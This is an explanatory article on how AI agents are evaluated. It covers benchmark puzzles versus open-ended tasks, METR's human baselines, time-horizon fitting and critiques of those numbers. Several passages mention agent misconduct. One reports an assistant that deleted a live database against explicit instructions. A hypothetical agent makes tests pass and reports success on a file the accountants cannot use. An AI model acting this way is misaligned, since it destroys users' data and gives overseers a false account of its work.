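# Measuring AI agents on open-ended real-world tasks and on benchmark puzzles

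## What separates a benchmark puzzle from an open-ended product task

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or files. A model is acting as an agent when it opens a spreadsheet, finds the broken formula, corrects it and saves the file, and as a chatbot when it only explains how to make the repair. Agents now modify code, manage databases and run multi-step office processes, and anyone who gives them such work needs some idea of how much they can do alone.

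Much of the public evidence about AI agents comes from benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks that many models attempt under the same conditions. Benchmark tasks tend to resemble exam problems, with a clear question and an answer key, but much of the work people would like to hand over to agents has neither.

### What happens in a benchmark run

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way to build benchmark tasks. The paper comes mostly from researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In the largest of its three task collections, each task consists of written instructions, starter resources (usually code, data and documentation) and a scoring function. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. The scoring function is code that returns a number between 0 and 1, and where partial scores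 are possible, the researchers set a threshold for success.

A language model only produces text, so an evaluator has to connect it to a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. In the simplest harness that Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes one command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and they repeat this until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. Such limits may apply to time, money or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A better harness can raise the same model's score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, therefore treats any result as a measure of the model and the harness together. Because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, evaluators usually run each task several times.

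Automatic scoring means judging a result with a program, such as a set of software tests. A good scoring program checks what the agent did rather than what it claims to have done. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the program checks whether the database contains the reservation. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from problems that users reported in public Python projects, works the same way. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others.

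The alternative to tests is expert review, in which a qualified person judges whether the result could be accepted and used. Anthropic considers human judgment the gold standard, but slow and expensive. A second language model with a written rubric can replace the expert, though someone then has to check its judgments against human ones. Tests avoid these problems. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), evaluators can reuse them, they run quickly, and nobody has to read the agent's work. They also apply the same standard to every model, which is the main purpose of a benchmark.

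A program can check only what somebody specified in advance, so the designer of a benchmark puzzle has to remove every ambiguity from the request. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Its guide cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that found a typical flaw. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, an agent can do everything right and still fail. Stating the location in the instructions fixes the problem. Such fixes make a benchmark fairer, but each one also removes a little of the ambiguity that makes ordinary requests hard.

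The end product is a puzzle-like task: one with complete instructions, no need for outside context and a result that a program can check.

### Five properties that "real-world" runs together

Tasks that aren't benchmark puzzles are usually called "real-world". The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists what people tend to mean by the term. Tasks at work connect to other tasks and involve other people, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues can disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. Each feature is the basis for a different criticism of benchmarks, and a task can have some of the features without the others.

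The first difference is how completely the person states the request. User intent is what the person making a request wants, including requirements they did not write down. Even a tiny task can depend on it. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4o had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. It searched only among buildings completed in 1972, a reading that fits the wording but that hardly anyone would intend.

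Tasks also differ in how much prior context they require. Kwa and colleagues define this as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts, such as a memory of past bugs or a sense of whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough fix. They gave outside programmers some problems from one of their own code repositories. One consisted of little more than an error message from a plotting script. A maintainer of the repository fixed it in 5 minutes and an outsider in 81, and both solutions received full marks. The outsider understood the goal but took sixteen times as long because he or she didn't know the code.

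The result of the same request can be scored by tests or judged by people. METR reprints a request to stdlib-js, an open-source code library, for a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting characters made of several pieces, such as some emoji. The request shows the exact form of the function and links to related code, and the human author wrote 26 tests for it. METR scored agents on those tests and also had people judge whether the project could accept the code as it stood. Even with a nearly perfect specification, the tests were not enough to judge the code, because acceptance also depended on documentation, formatting, the agent's own tests and how easily others could maintain the work.

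Whether a mistake can be undone has little to do with how long or vague the task is. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks penalize a single error, whereas one blunder can decide a chess game. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite clear instructions not to.

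A task's length and its vagueness are unrelated in principle. Length attracts the most attention because the best-known measure of agents, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. One task in the collection of Kwa and colleagues takes a skilled person about eight hours but has a precise target. The goal is to make a program that simulates stock trades thirty times faster without changing what it does. By contrast, a manager might ask a new assistant to "tidy up the budget slide for Thursday". That job takes ten minutes, and nearly all of its difficulty lies in knowing who will be in the room and what they object to.

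The main contrast to a benchmark puzzle is an open-ended product task, which is a request for something a person will use. The requester leaves some of the criteria for a good result unstated, and several results could be acceptable. These tasks can be short, but they often also require context, an expert judge, and some care with irreversible steps.

### One export function, requested twice

Suppose a small company keeps its invoices in a program that its staff wrote, and the program has a function that exports invoices to a file.

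In the first form of the job, an agent receives the code and twelve tests, and has to make all twelve pass. They check that the export:

1. writes seven column headings in a given order, with commas between them;
2. never spreads one invoice over two rows;
3. writes dates as year, month, day;
4. writes amounts with a decimal point and two decimals;
5. puts quotation marks around names that contain commas;
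6. doubles any quotation mark inside a name;
7. preserves accented letters;
8. produces only the headings when there are no invoices;
9. leaves out cancelled invoices;
10. shows refunds as negative amounts;
11. handles ten thousand invoices in under five seconds;
12. reports a particular error when it cannot write to the disk.

The programming may be hard or easy. Either way, nobody could dispute whether the agent has finished.

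In the second form, the office manager writes: "make the export work for our accountants".

The agent now has to find out what is wrong. The export may crash, produce a file that the accountants cannot import, or produce one that imports without errors but has the wrong figures. The right fix depends on which accounting program they use, what file format it accepts, whether it requires a decimal comma, and whether it needs the tax split by rate. Some of the answers are in the program's documentation. Others are in an email thread that the agent may not be able to access. A few aren't written down anywhere, because the accountants have been correcting the file by hand every quarter and never mentioned it.

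The agent has to make several choices that no document settles. It could change the existing export, which might break a warehouse script that reads the file every night, or add a second export, which would leave the company with two to maintain. It has to decide whether a sale belongs to the quarter of the invoice or the quarter of the payment. It also has to judge which of these questions are worth asking the office manager and which it can safely answer itself.

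Checking the result is also different. A sensible check would be to export a quarter the accountants have already closed and compare the totals with their books. A better one would be to have an accountant import the file, but an agent with only a copy of the code can't do either check.

Suppose this second agent finds the twelve tests in the repository, makes them all pass and reports that the export works. The accountants' computers use German settings, under which the spreadsheet program expects semicolons between columns, so each row lands in a single cell. The accountants need a separate line for each tax rate, but the file has one line per invoice. The file also omits cancelled invoices, which the accountants want to see because any gap in the invoice numbers needs an explanation. The agent did everything the tests check for, but the tests require all three faults. If nobody notices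 the missing lines before the tax return goes out, rerunning the export will not repair the damage.

One feature that makes tasks messy, according to Kwa and colleagues, is that an agent can meet every stated condition and still deliver something useless for the implied purpose. They give the example of an agent that is asked for a good small language model and delivers one that reaches the required accuracy but takes a minute to produce a single token.

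Conversely, an agent that wrote the file in the accounting program's own import format might fail most of the twelve tests but completely solve the office manager's problem. Anthropic reports a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy during a customer-service benchmark. The benchmark counted this as a failure, although the solution was better for the simulated customer than the one the designers had in mind.

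Once the accountants have answered all the questions, someone could turn the answers into twelve new tests, which would make the second job a puzzle-like task. Getting from the message to the tests is a large part of the work. A benchmark designer who writes the tests has already done that part, so the score covers only the rest.

### Autonomy, capability and reliability

Whether an agent could handle the office manager's message alone is a question about autonomy, which is how much of a task an agent completes acceptably without intervention. An intervention is a correction, answer or approval from a person while the agent is working. An agent that asks which accounting program the firm uses, and then delivers a file the accountants can import, has needed one intervention. If it delivers the twelve-test version without asking anything, it has needed none, but this is not evidence of autonomy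 because it has not completed the task acceptably.

Capability is what an agent can do, and benchmark scores are the usual evidence for it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes capability from autonomy, which it treats as a design choice about how far an agent operates without its user. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a simple one can have a great deal if it performs one narrow calculation in the background all day. This definition concerns what developers let an agent do, while the earlier definition concerns what it manages to do, but a benchmark score is an incomplete measure of autonomy under both. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

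Feng and colleagues sketch a more direct method, which they call assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user starts giving approvals and rejections. If that is not enough, the user adds feedback and direction, and then moves to closer forms of collaboration. The method measures the least user involvement the agent needs to reach the target. Evaluators must keep careful records, because approving a plan and rewriting half the code are both interventions but provide very different amounts of help. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to document when, why and how people step in.

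Reliability is another property, which Rabanser and colleagues divide into consistency from run to run, robustness when conditions change slightly, predictability of failure, and safety, by which they mean a limit on how bad failures are. An average score cannot replace their measure of consistent outcomes. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall consistency is the mean across tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task therefore scores 0, while one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others scores 1. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the user of the second agent can learn which tasks to give it.

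Inconsistent success is a problem for unsupervised work. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If that agent prepares the export every quarter and the office manager cannot tell a bad file from a good one, somebody has to check all four files each year. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

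An agent that cannot make twelve tests pass in the first form of the export job is unlikely to satisfy the accountants in the second, so success on the first is some evidence of success on the second. How much evidence is in dispute. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores may rise faster than usefulness, and the accountants might still have to correct the file by hand. METR shares the worry, but its reviewers also saw agents make partial progress on documentation and code quality, which the tests don't measure. It considers it possible that this side of the work is improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. If so, today's benchmark scores would be an early indication of useful work to come.

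## How human completion times are measured

To measure whether a model can do "one-hour tasks", researchers first need to know which tasks take people an hour. METR times people, whom it calls baseliners, on the same tasks it gives the agents, and calls the resulting records human baselines. For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these baselines, totalling 2,529 hours of work. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures to find its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve uses the human times as task lengths, so if those times were all double their true values, every model's time horizon would be doubled too.

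To time its tasks, METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of expertise in the relevant field, so that the times are meaningful to those who employ such people. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, the METR researcher who led the work on the largest task set, explains that timing random people would not be very useful because they don't do such tasks in real life.

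### Three sets of tasks

The shortest tasks, called Software Atomic Actions or SWAA, take between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of them, people choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each measurement, which would make such short times meaningless, so its staff did these tasks in a web application built for the purpose. The timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. They had one try at each multiple-choice question, to discourage guessing, but could retry fill-in-the-blank questions until they answered correctly or skipped them. METR collected four runs for each multiple-choice task and three for each of the others. It started with 71 tasks and removed those that more than one person failed, which left 66. People succeeded in 236 of the 249 runs.

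HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, covers longer work in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses some of the tasks, reports that the full set contains 189. Kwa and colleagues used 97, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. The baseliners were outside contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Each had a target score, which METR later applied to the agents as well. METR discarded runs with problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

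Nathan Witkin's critique, *Against the METR graph*, reports that 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, about four each, and that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. He puts their pay at $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully.

RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. In one, people receive a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside the model) and have to restore as much of its performance as they can. Since such a task has no natural end, METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could and allowed them to use AI tools. It then assigned every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. The AI tools may have raised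 that average.

Out of 558 human runs on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. (An appendix gives the same number of successes for HCAST alone, but out of about 460 attempts.) Tasks with at least one success averaged between three and four successful runs. More runs would have been expensive. At the hourly rates Witkin reports, 2,529 hours cost between $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses.

Some tasks had no successful run under METR's rules, so METR's researchers estimated their completion times from similar tasks and from informal runs in which staff had checked that a task worked. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists 76 HCAST tasks with measured times and 21 with estimates. In the AXRP interview, Rein describes one task for which he doesn't think METR ever got a baseline. The task is to find two inputs that produce the same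 output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that condenses data into a short code. It requires a good understanding of published attacks on the algorithm and the ability to adapt one of them.

### From several runs to one task length

METR averages completion times using the geometric mean, which gives the slowest run less influence than the arithmetic mean does. If three baseliners finish a task in 40, 60 and 150 minutes, the arithmetic mean is about 83 minutes, while the geometric mean, the cube root of the three times multiplied together, is about 71 minutes. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, so people tend to differ by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. They also found that it predicts the models' success better. In a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main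 authors estimates that the arithmetic mean would make the average task length about 25% higher.

Suppose a fourth person gives up after 200 minutes. METR drops the run, so its estimate of the task's length stays at 71 minutes. If METR counted the run as a finish at 200 minutes, the geometric mean would rise to about 92 minutes, which would still be too low because the person had not finished. Survival analysis, a technique used in medical statistics for patients who leave a study before its end, treats the run as a completion time of more than 200 minutes. If the times are log-normal, the best estimate of the typical time is then about 104 minutes, nearly 50% above METR's figure. An agent that completes the task would be credited with a 104-minute task instead of a 71-minute one for the same work.

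Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because they had too few runs to estimate how the chance of success on each task grows with time. They also doubted that they could learn much about the tasks from the failures. Some people lacked the right expertise, while others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps from boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme added to the problem, because a contractor who was stuck could often expect to earn more by making a quick guess and moving on to another task.

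But some people must have failed because the task was hard. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half the baseliners succeeded, so the recorded times come from a minority who may have been unusually good or had a lucky idea. Kwa and colleagues accept that this probably makes long tasks look shorter, and models less capable, than they really are.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the models. The result was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this artificially low because the baseliners had an incentive to give up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay that reanalyses METR's data, argues for using the human success rates anyway, because METR requires the same success rate from a model on an eight-hour task as on a ten-minute one, even though people also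 become less reliable as tasks get longer. The point is fair, but a model that outperforms people who left because another task paid better has not necessarily outperformed people who were trying to finish.

On AXRP, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out to Rein that timing only the people who succeed ignores how few people can do a task. Someone who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand needs a couple of minutes, and someone who can solve a simple type of differential equation may need about the same. The two tasks get the same length, although far fewer people can do the second. Rein replies that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure, because models can already answer questions that very few people can and still fail at ordinary chores. He thinks of time as a rough substitute for the number of actions a task requires. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research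 on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as that number. Such a count would not depend on who did the task, but Rein expects it to be harder to estimate than time.

### An hour of whose time?

METR's baseliners know their field but have not worked on the particular code before. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own repositories on several recent issues, including the broken plotting script described earlier. They also gave the issues to three models from 2024. Maintainers gave each solution a score of 1 if it could be merged as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

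| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error in a plotting script | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights runs | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of an issue that contained two jobs | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0.02 |

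The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, though on the third job the contractor had a slightly different version. The contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques that the maintainers used every day, and one question was what "bootstrapping" meant. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

The last job shows how the measurement depends on who is timed. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. Going by the maintainer's time, a model that usually succeeds on five-minute tasks should have managed it, but every model failed in about 30 attempts. That result is unsurprising given the contractor's time. Across all the issues, the models' results were reasonably consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

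METR's "one-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable outsider an hour. If the same ratios applied, someone who knew the code would need only 3 to 12 minutes. Four comparisons from a single repository cannot establish a general ratio, and the gap should be smaller on METR's benchmark tasks, which METR designed to need little context. The gap matters most for employers applying the number to their own code, who will probably expect too much if they take a one-hour horizon to mean an hour of a senior programmer's time.

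Even when a task needs little context, people take a while to get started. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 runs and noted how the baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore involve between two and a half and seven and a half minutes of actual work. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time refreshing their memory of skills such as setting up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic.

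The baseliners' skill has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues believe their baseliners were much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured times shorter than the average engineer's. METR adds in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

### A clock or a score to beat

For HCAST, METR measures how long people take to reach a fixed standard of quality. In RE-Bench, people work for a fixed time and their results are scored, which gives the agents a score to beat. A fixed time limit suits tasks with no clear end point, such as making a program faster. It also means that runs by people who did badly still count if they worked for the full time, whereas HCAST would exclude them.

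Comparing people and agents at several equal time limits also shows how much each gains from more time. On RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced in 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with a total of 32 hours across several attempts. Which group appears better therefore depends on the time limit.

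Those agents are long out of date. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues give OpenAI's newer o3 a 40% success rate against the eight-hour human average, compared with 11% for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% for o1-preview. But this success rate discards much of what RE-Bench measures, because an agent that narrowly misses the human average gets the same zero as one that achieves nothing. It therefore leaves out most of the earlier models' partial progress.

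METR has since applied the equal-budget idea to money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tried the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. To compute the human side of the comparison, METR had to estimate how many hours people had put into the contest's 82 recorded improvements.

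### When there is no measured time

To estimate the human time, METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for every 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but neither method involved timing anyone, and METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The contributors said that most of the hours had gone into ideas that didn't work, and someone who sees only the successful change could easily miss those hours.

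Having annotators read a task and estimate how long it would take is cheaper and more common than timing people as they do it. Annotators sorted every task in the Python benchmark SWE-bench Verified into four groups: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Kwa and colleagues checked a few of these estimates by timing contractors. Four tasks from the shortest group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of about 33 minutes. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour group took between two and three hours, as estimated. When METR calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, it used the annotators' estimates and counted every task in the shortest group as about 4 minutes long.

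Part of this gap is again due to context. The annotators had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, but METR's contractors didn't have that familiarity. It shortens a small repair by a much larger proportion than a long one. The resulting error affects weaker models most, because they succeed mainly on the easy tasks, whose estimated times are too short, and so their horizons come out too short as well. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, whereas the stronger o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes respectively. Progress therefore looks faster with the annotators' times than with measured ones.

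Records of freelance work, though made for other purposes, can help estimate how long people take to complete tasks. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, uses the hours that freelancers reported. SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork, has a price for every job, which ought to be a decent proxy for hours. But OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it, and the METR researcher who wrote the January note says he still does not know why. Price may be a worse proxy for time than it seems, or time may be a worse guide to difficulty on these jobs than on METR's tasks.

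*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human completion times from the performance of models, so that each new benchmark doesn't need its own study of human workers. This could fill gaps in a collection where many times are already known. It would be risky for tasks unlike any that people have been timed on, because the method would have to assume that tasks that are hard for models also take people a long time. The ten files of comments are a counterexample to that assumption, at least going by the maintainers' times.

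Estimates matter more as models improve, because testing the best models requires long tasks, and long tasks are the hardest to time. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and revised the human times of 26 existing tasks. Most of the longer tasks had no baselines at that point, according to METR's January note. Tom Cunningham, a colleague quoted in the note, warns that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of these tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. A further update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

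### Witkin's objections

Witkin thinks the data on human completion times is weak enough to undermine the whole benchmark. He calculates that METR had about three successful runs per task, many of them by the same people and all of them by people in its staff's social network. In his view, this is not enough to infer how long software engineers in general would take. He also objects that METR paid participants by the hour, so those who took longer earned more.

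The bonuses complicate the second point. By Witkin's own account, everyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. The fastest also received their full rate multiplied by that average. Suppose three people who earn $80 an hour finish a task in one, two and three hours. The average is two hours, so each gets $80 for succeeding, and the fastest gets another $160. Including hourly pay, they earn $320, $240 and $320.

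The slowest person thus earns as much from the task as the fastest, which supports Witkin. But the fastest earns $320 for an hour's work and the slowest about $107 an hour, so anyone with another task or client waiting had a good reason to hurry. The stronger incentive may have differed between baseliners, depending on how much other work they had. If the pay did slow people down, it made tasks look longer and the models more capable. Leaving out failed runs has the opposite effect, but no one has shown that the two errors cancel out.

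METR does not claim that its human times are precise. The January note, which responds to critics in general and does not name Witkin, acknowledges that the tasks with baselines have few of them. Its author also expects that different reasonable conventions for human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. He responds that the paper's main purpose was to estimate how fast horizons grow. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so the trend changes little if one of them really takes 90 minutes instead of 60.

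Kwa and colleagues tested this by multiplying every task's length by a random factor, drawn from the variation they had observed between baseliners. This had little effect on their forecast. They also repeated the analysis using only the fastest run on each task, then only the slowest, and the results were largely unchanged.

These tests answer the complaint that three runs per task are too few well, but the complaint about METR's network less well. If nearly all the baseliners are faster than ordinary engineers, every measured time is too short, and the random variation among those times will not reveal it. A bias that is the same for all tasks changes the horizons but not their growth rate.

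In a comment at Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin replies that similar trends on other benchmarks don't help METR's case, because many of the human times behind them are annotators' guesses and so share some of the same errors. The results for SWE-bench Verified lend him some support, since annotators' guesses changed the apparent speed of progress on that benchmark.

### How much the errors change the results

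*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, quantifies several of these problems. ErnestScribbler posted it on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, along with the code, nearly all of which an AI had written. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The reanalysis instead accounts for the small number of runs, the failed attempts and the tasks with only an estimated time, and then recalculates the models' time horizons and their doubling time.

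Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so a one-hour horizon would become about 77 to 88 minutes. A systematic error had the largest effect. If all the human times are wrong in the same direction, by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3, so a one-hour horizon could actually be 26 minutes or 2 hours and 18 minutes.

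The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because scaling every human time by the same factor doesn't change how many times the horizon doubles. If one model has a horizon of one hour and a later model has four, the horizon has doubled twice. If every human time was too short by a factor of 2.3, the true horizons are 2.3 and 9.2 hours, which is still two doublings. METR's numbers are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving on these tasks than of how long a task any one model can do.

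An error that grows with task length would distort the measured rate of progress. METR tried to match baseliners with suitable tasks, and it may have given the hardest ones to its strongest people. Long tasks would then look shorter than if the same people had done every task. If the later model's four-hour horizon should be eight hours, while the earlier model's one hour is correct, the horizon has doubled three times in the same period instead of twice, and progress has been faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for the necessary information.

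## Turning human times into a time horizon

Once every task has a human time, METR can measure how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model may fail some five-minute tasks and complete some five-hour ones, so METR fits a curve to all of the model's results and reads the time horizon from that curve.

### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues had each agent attempt each task about eight times and counted every run as a success or a failure. They assume that the chance of success depends on the length of the task as follows:

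chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings needed to get from the task's length to the horizon, and it is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. The steepness, β, sets how much difference each doubling makes. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the result into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, large positive numbers into almost 100% and large negative ones into almost 0%. A task as long as the horizon therefore has a 50% chance of success, whatever β is.

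The human times are fixed in advance, so a computer only has to find the h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures, using logistic regression. If the curve gives the agent a 90% chance on a task, the loss is small if the agent succeeds and large if it fails. The computer adjusts h and β to minimize the total loss. Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and large families could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

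Suppose the computer finds h = 240 minutes and β = 0.6 for some agent. The formula then gives these chances:

| Human time | Distance from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 4.9 doublings below | 95% |
| 48 minutes | 2.3 doublings below | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 doubling below | 65% |
| 4 hours | at the horizon | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 doubling above | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings above | 23% |

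σ equals 0.8 when its input is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Each doubling of task length changes the input by 0.6, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon. Halving 240 minutes 2.3 times gives about 48 minutes.

With a β of 1.2, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of 108 minutes. So two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in how reliable they are on shorter tasks. A β of about 0.6 is realistic for the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

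### What a four-hour horizon means

The four hours are a person's working time. The formula does not use the agent's own running time, so the result would be the same whether the agent took ten minutes or all night. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, warns that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do half of an eight-hour job. The curve describes METR's tasks, most of which involve software, and a job includes many other kinds of work. In March 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, Kwa and colleagues pointed out that these models could not reliably handle even remote executive assistance. Many of an assistant's tasks take far less than an hour, so task length cannot have been the main obstacle.

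An agent with a four-hour time horizon tends to complete some four-hour tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, rather than having a 50% chance on each. A user can't tell from a task's length which kind it is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task in METR's data. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, all the attempts should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%.

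It is also unclear why agents fail more often at longer tasks. Longer tasks may simply offer more chances to make a fatal mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines the idea that success declines exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay over time. If an agent had the same risk of failing in every minute of human work, and completed half of all four-hour tasks, its 80% horizon would be 77 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured larger gaps between the two horizons, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks at every length would also widen the gap, even if the risk within each task were constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another reanalysis of METR's data, argues that horizon curves cannot show how the risk changes during a task, and that researchers need repeated runs to find out.

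### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR's series begins with GPT-2, which could answer questions that take a person about two seconds. The table gives some later values. The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), its enlarged set of 228 tasks. Lee found the value for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's website in April.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
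|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may therefore be somewhat too high. METR had first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. The series also has gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation has limited capacity, so it measures some models late or not at all.

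To calculate how fast horizons grow, METR plots their logarithms against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The most recent model they measured, o3, was above the line. The TH1.1 release gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, so any forecast depends heavily on the starting year chosen for the fit.

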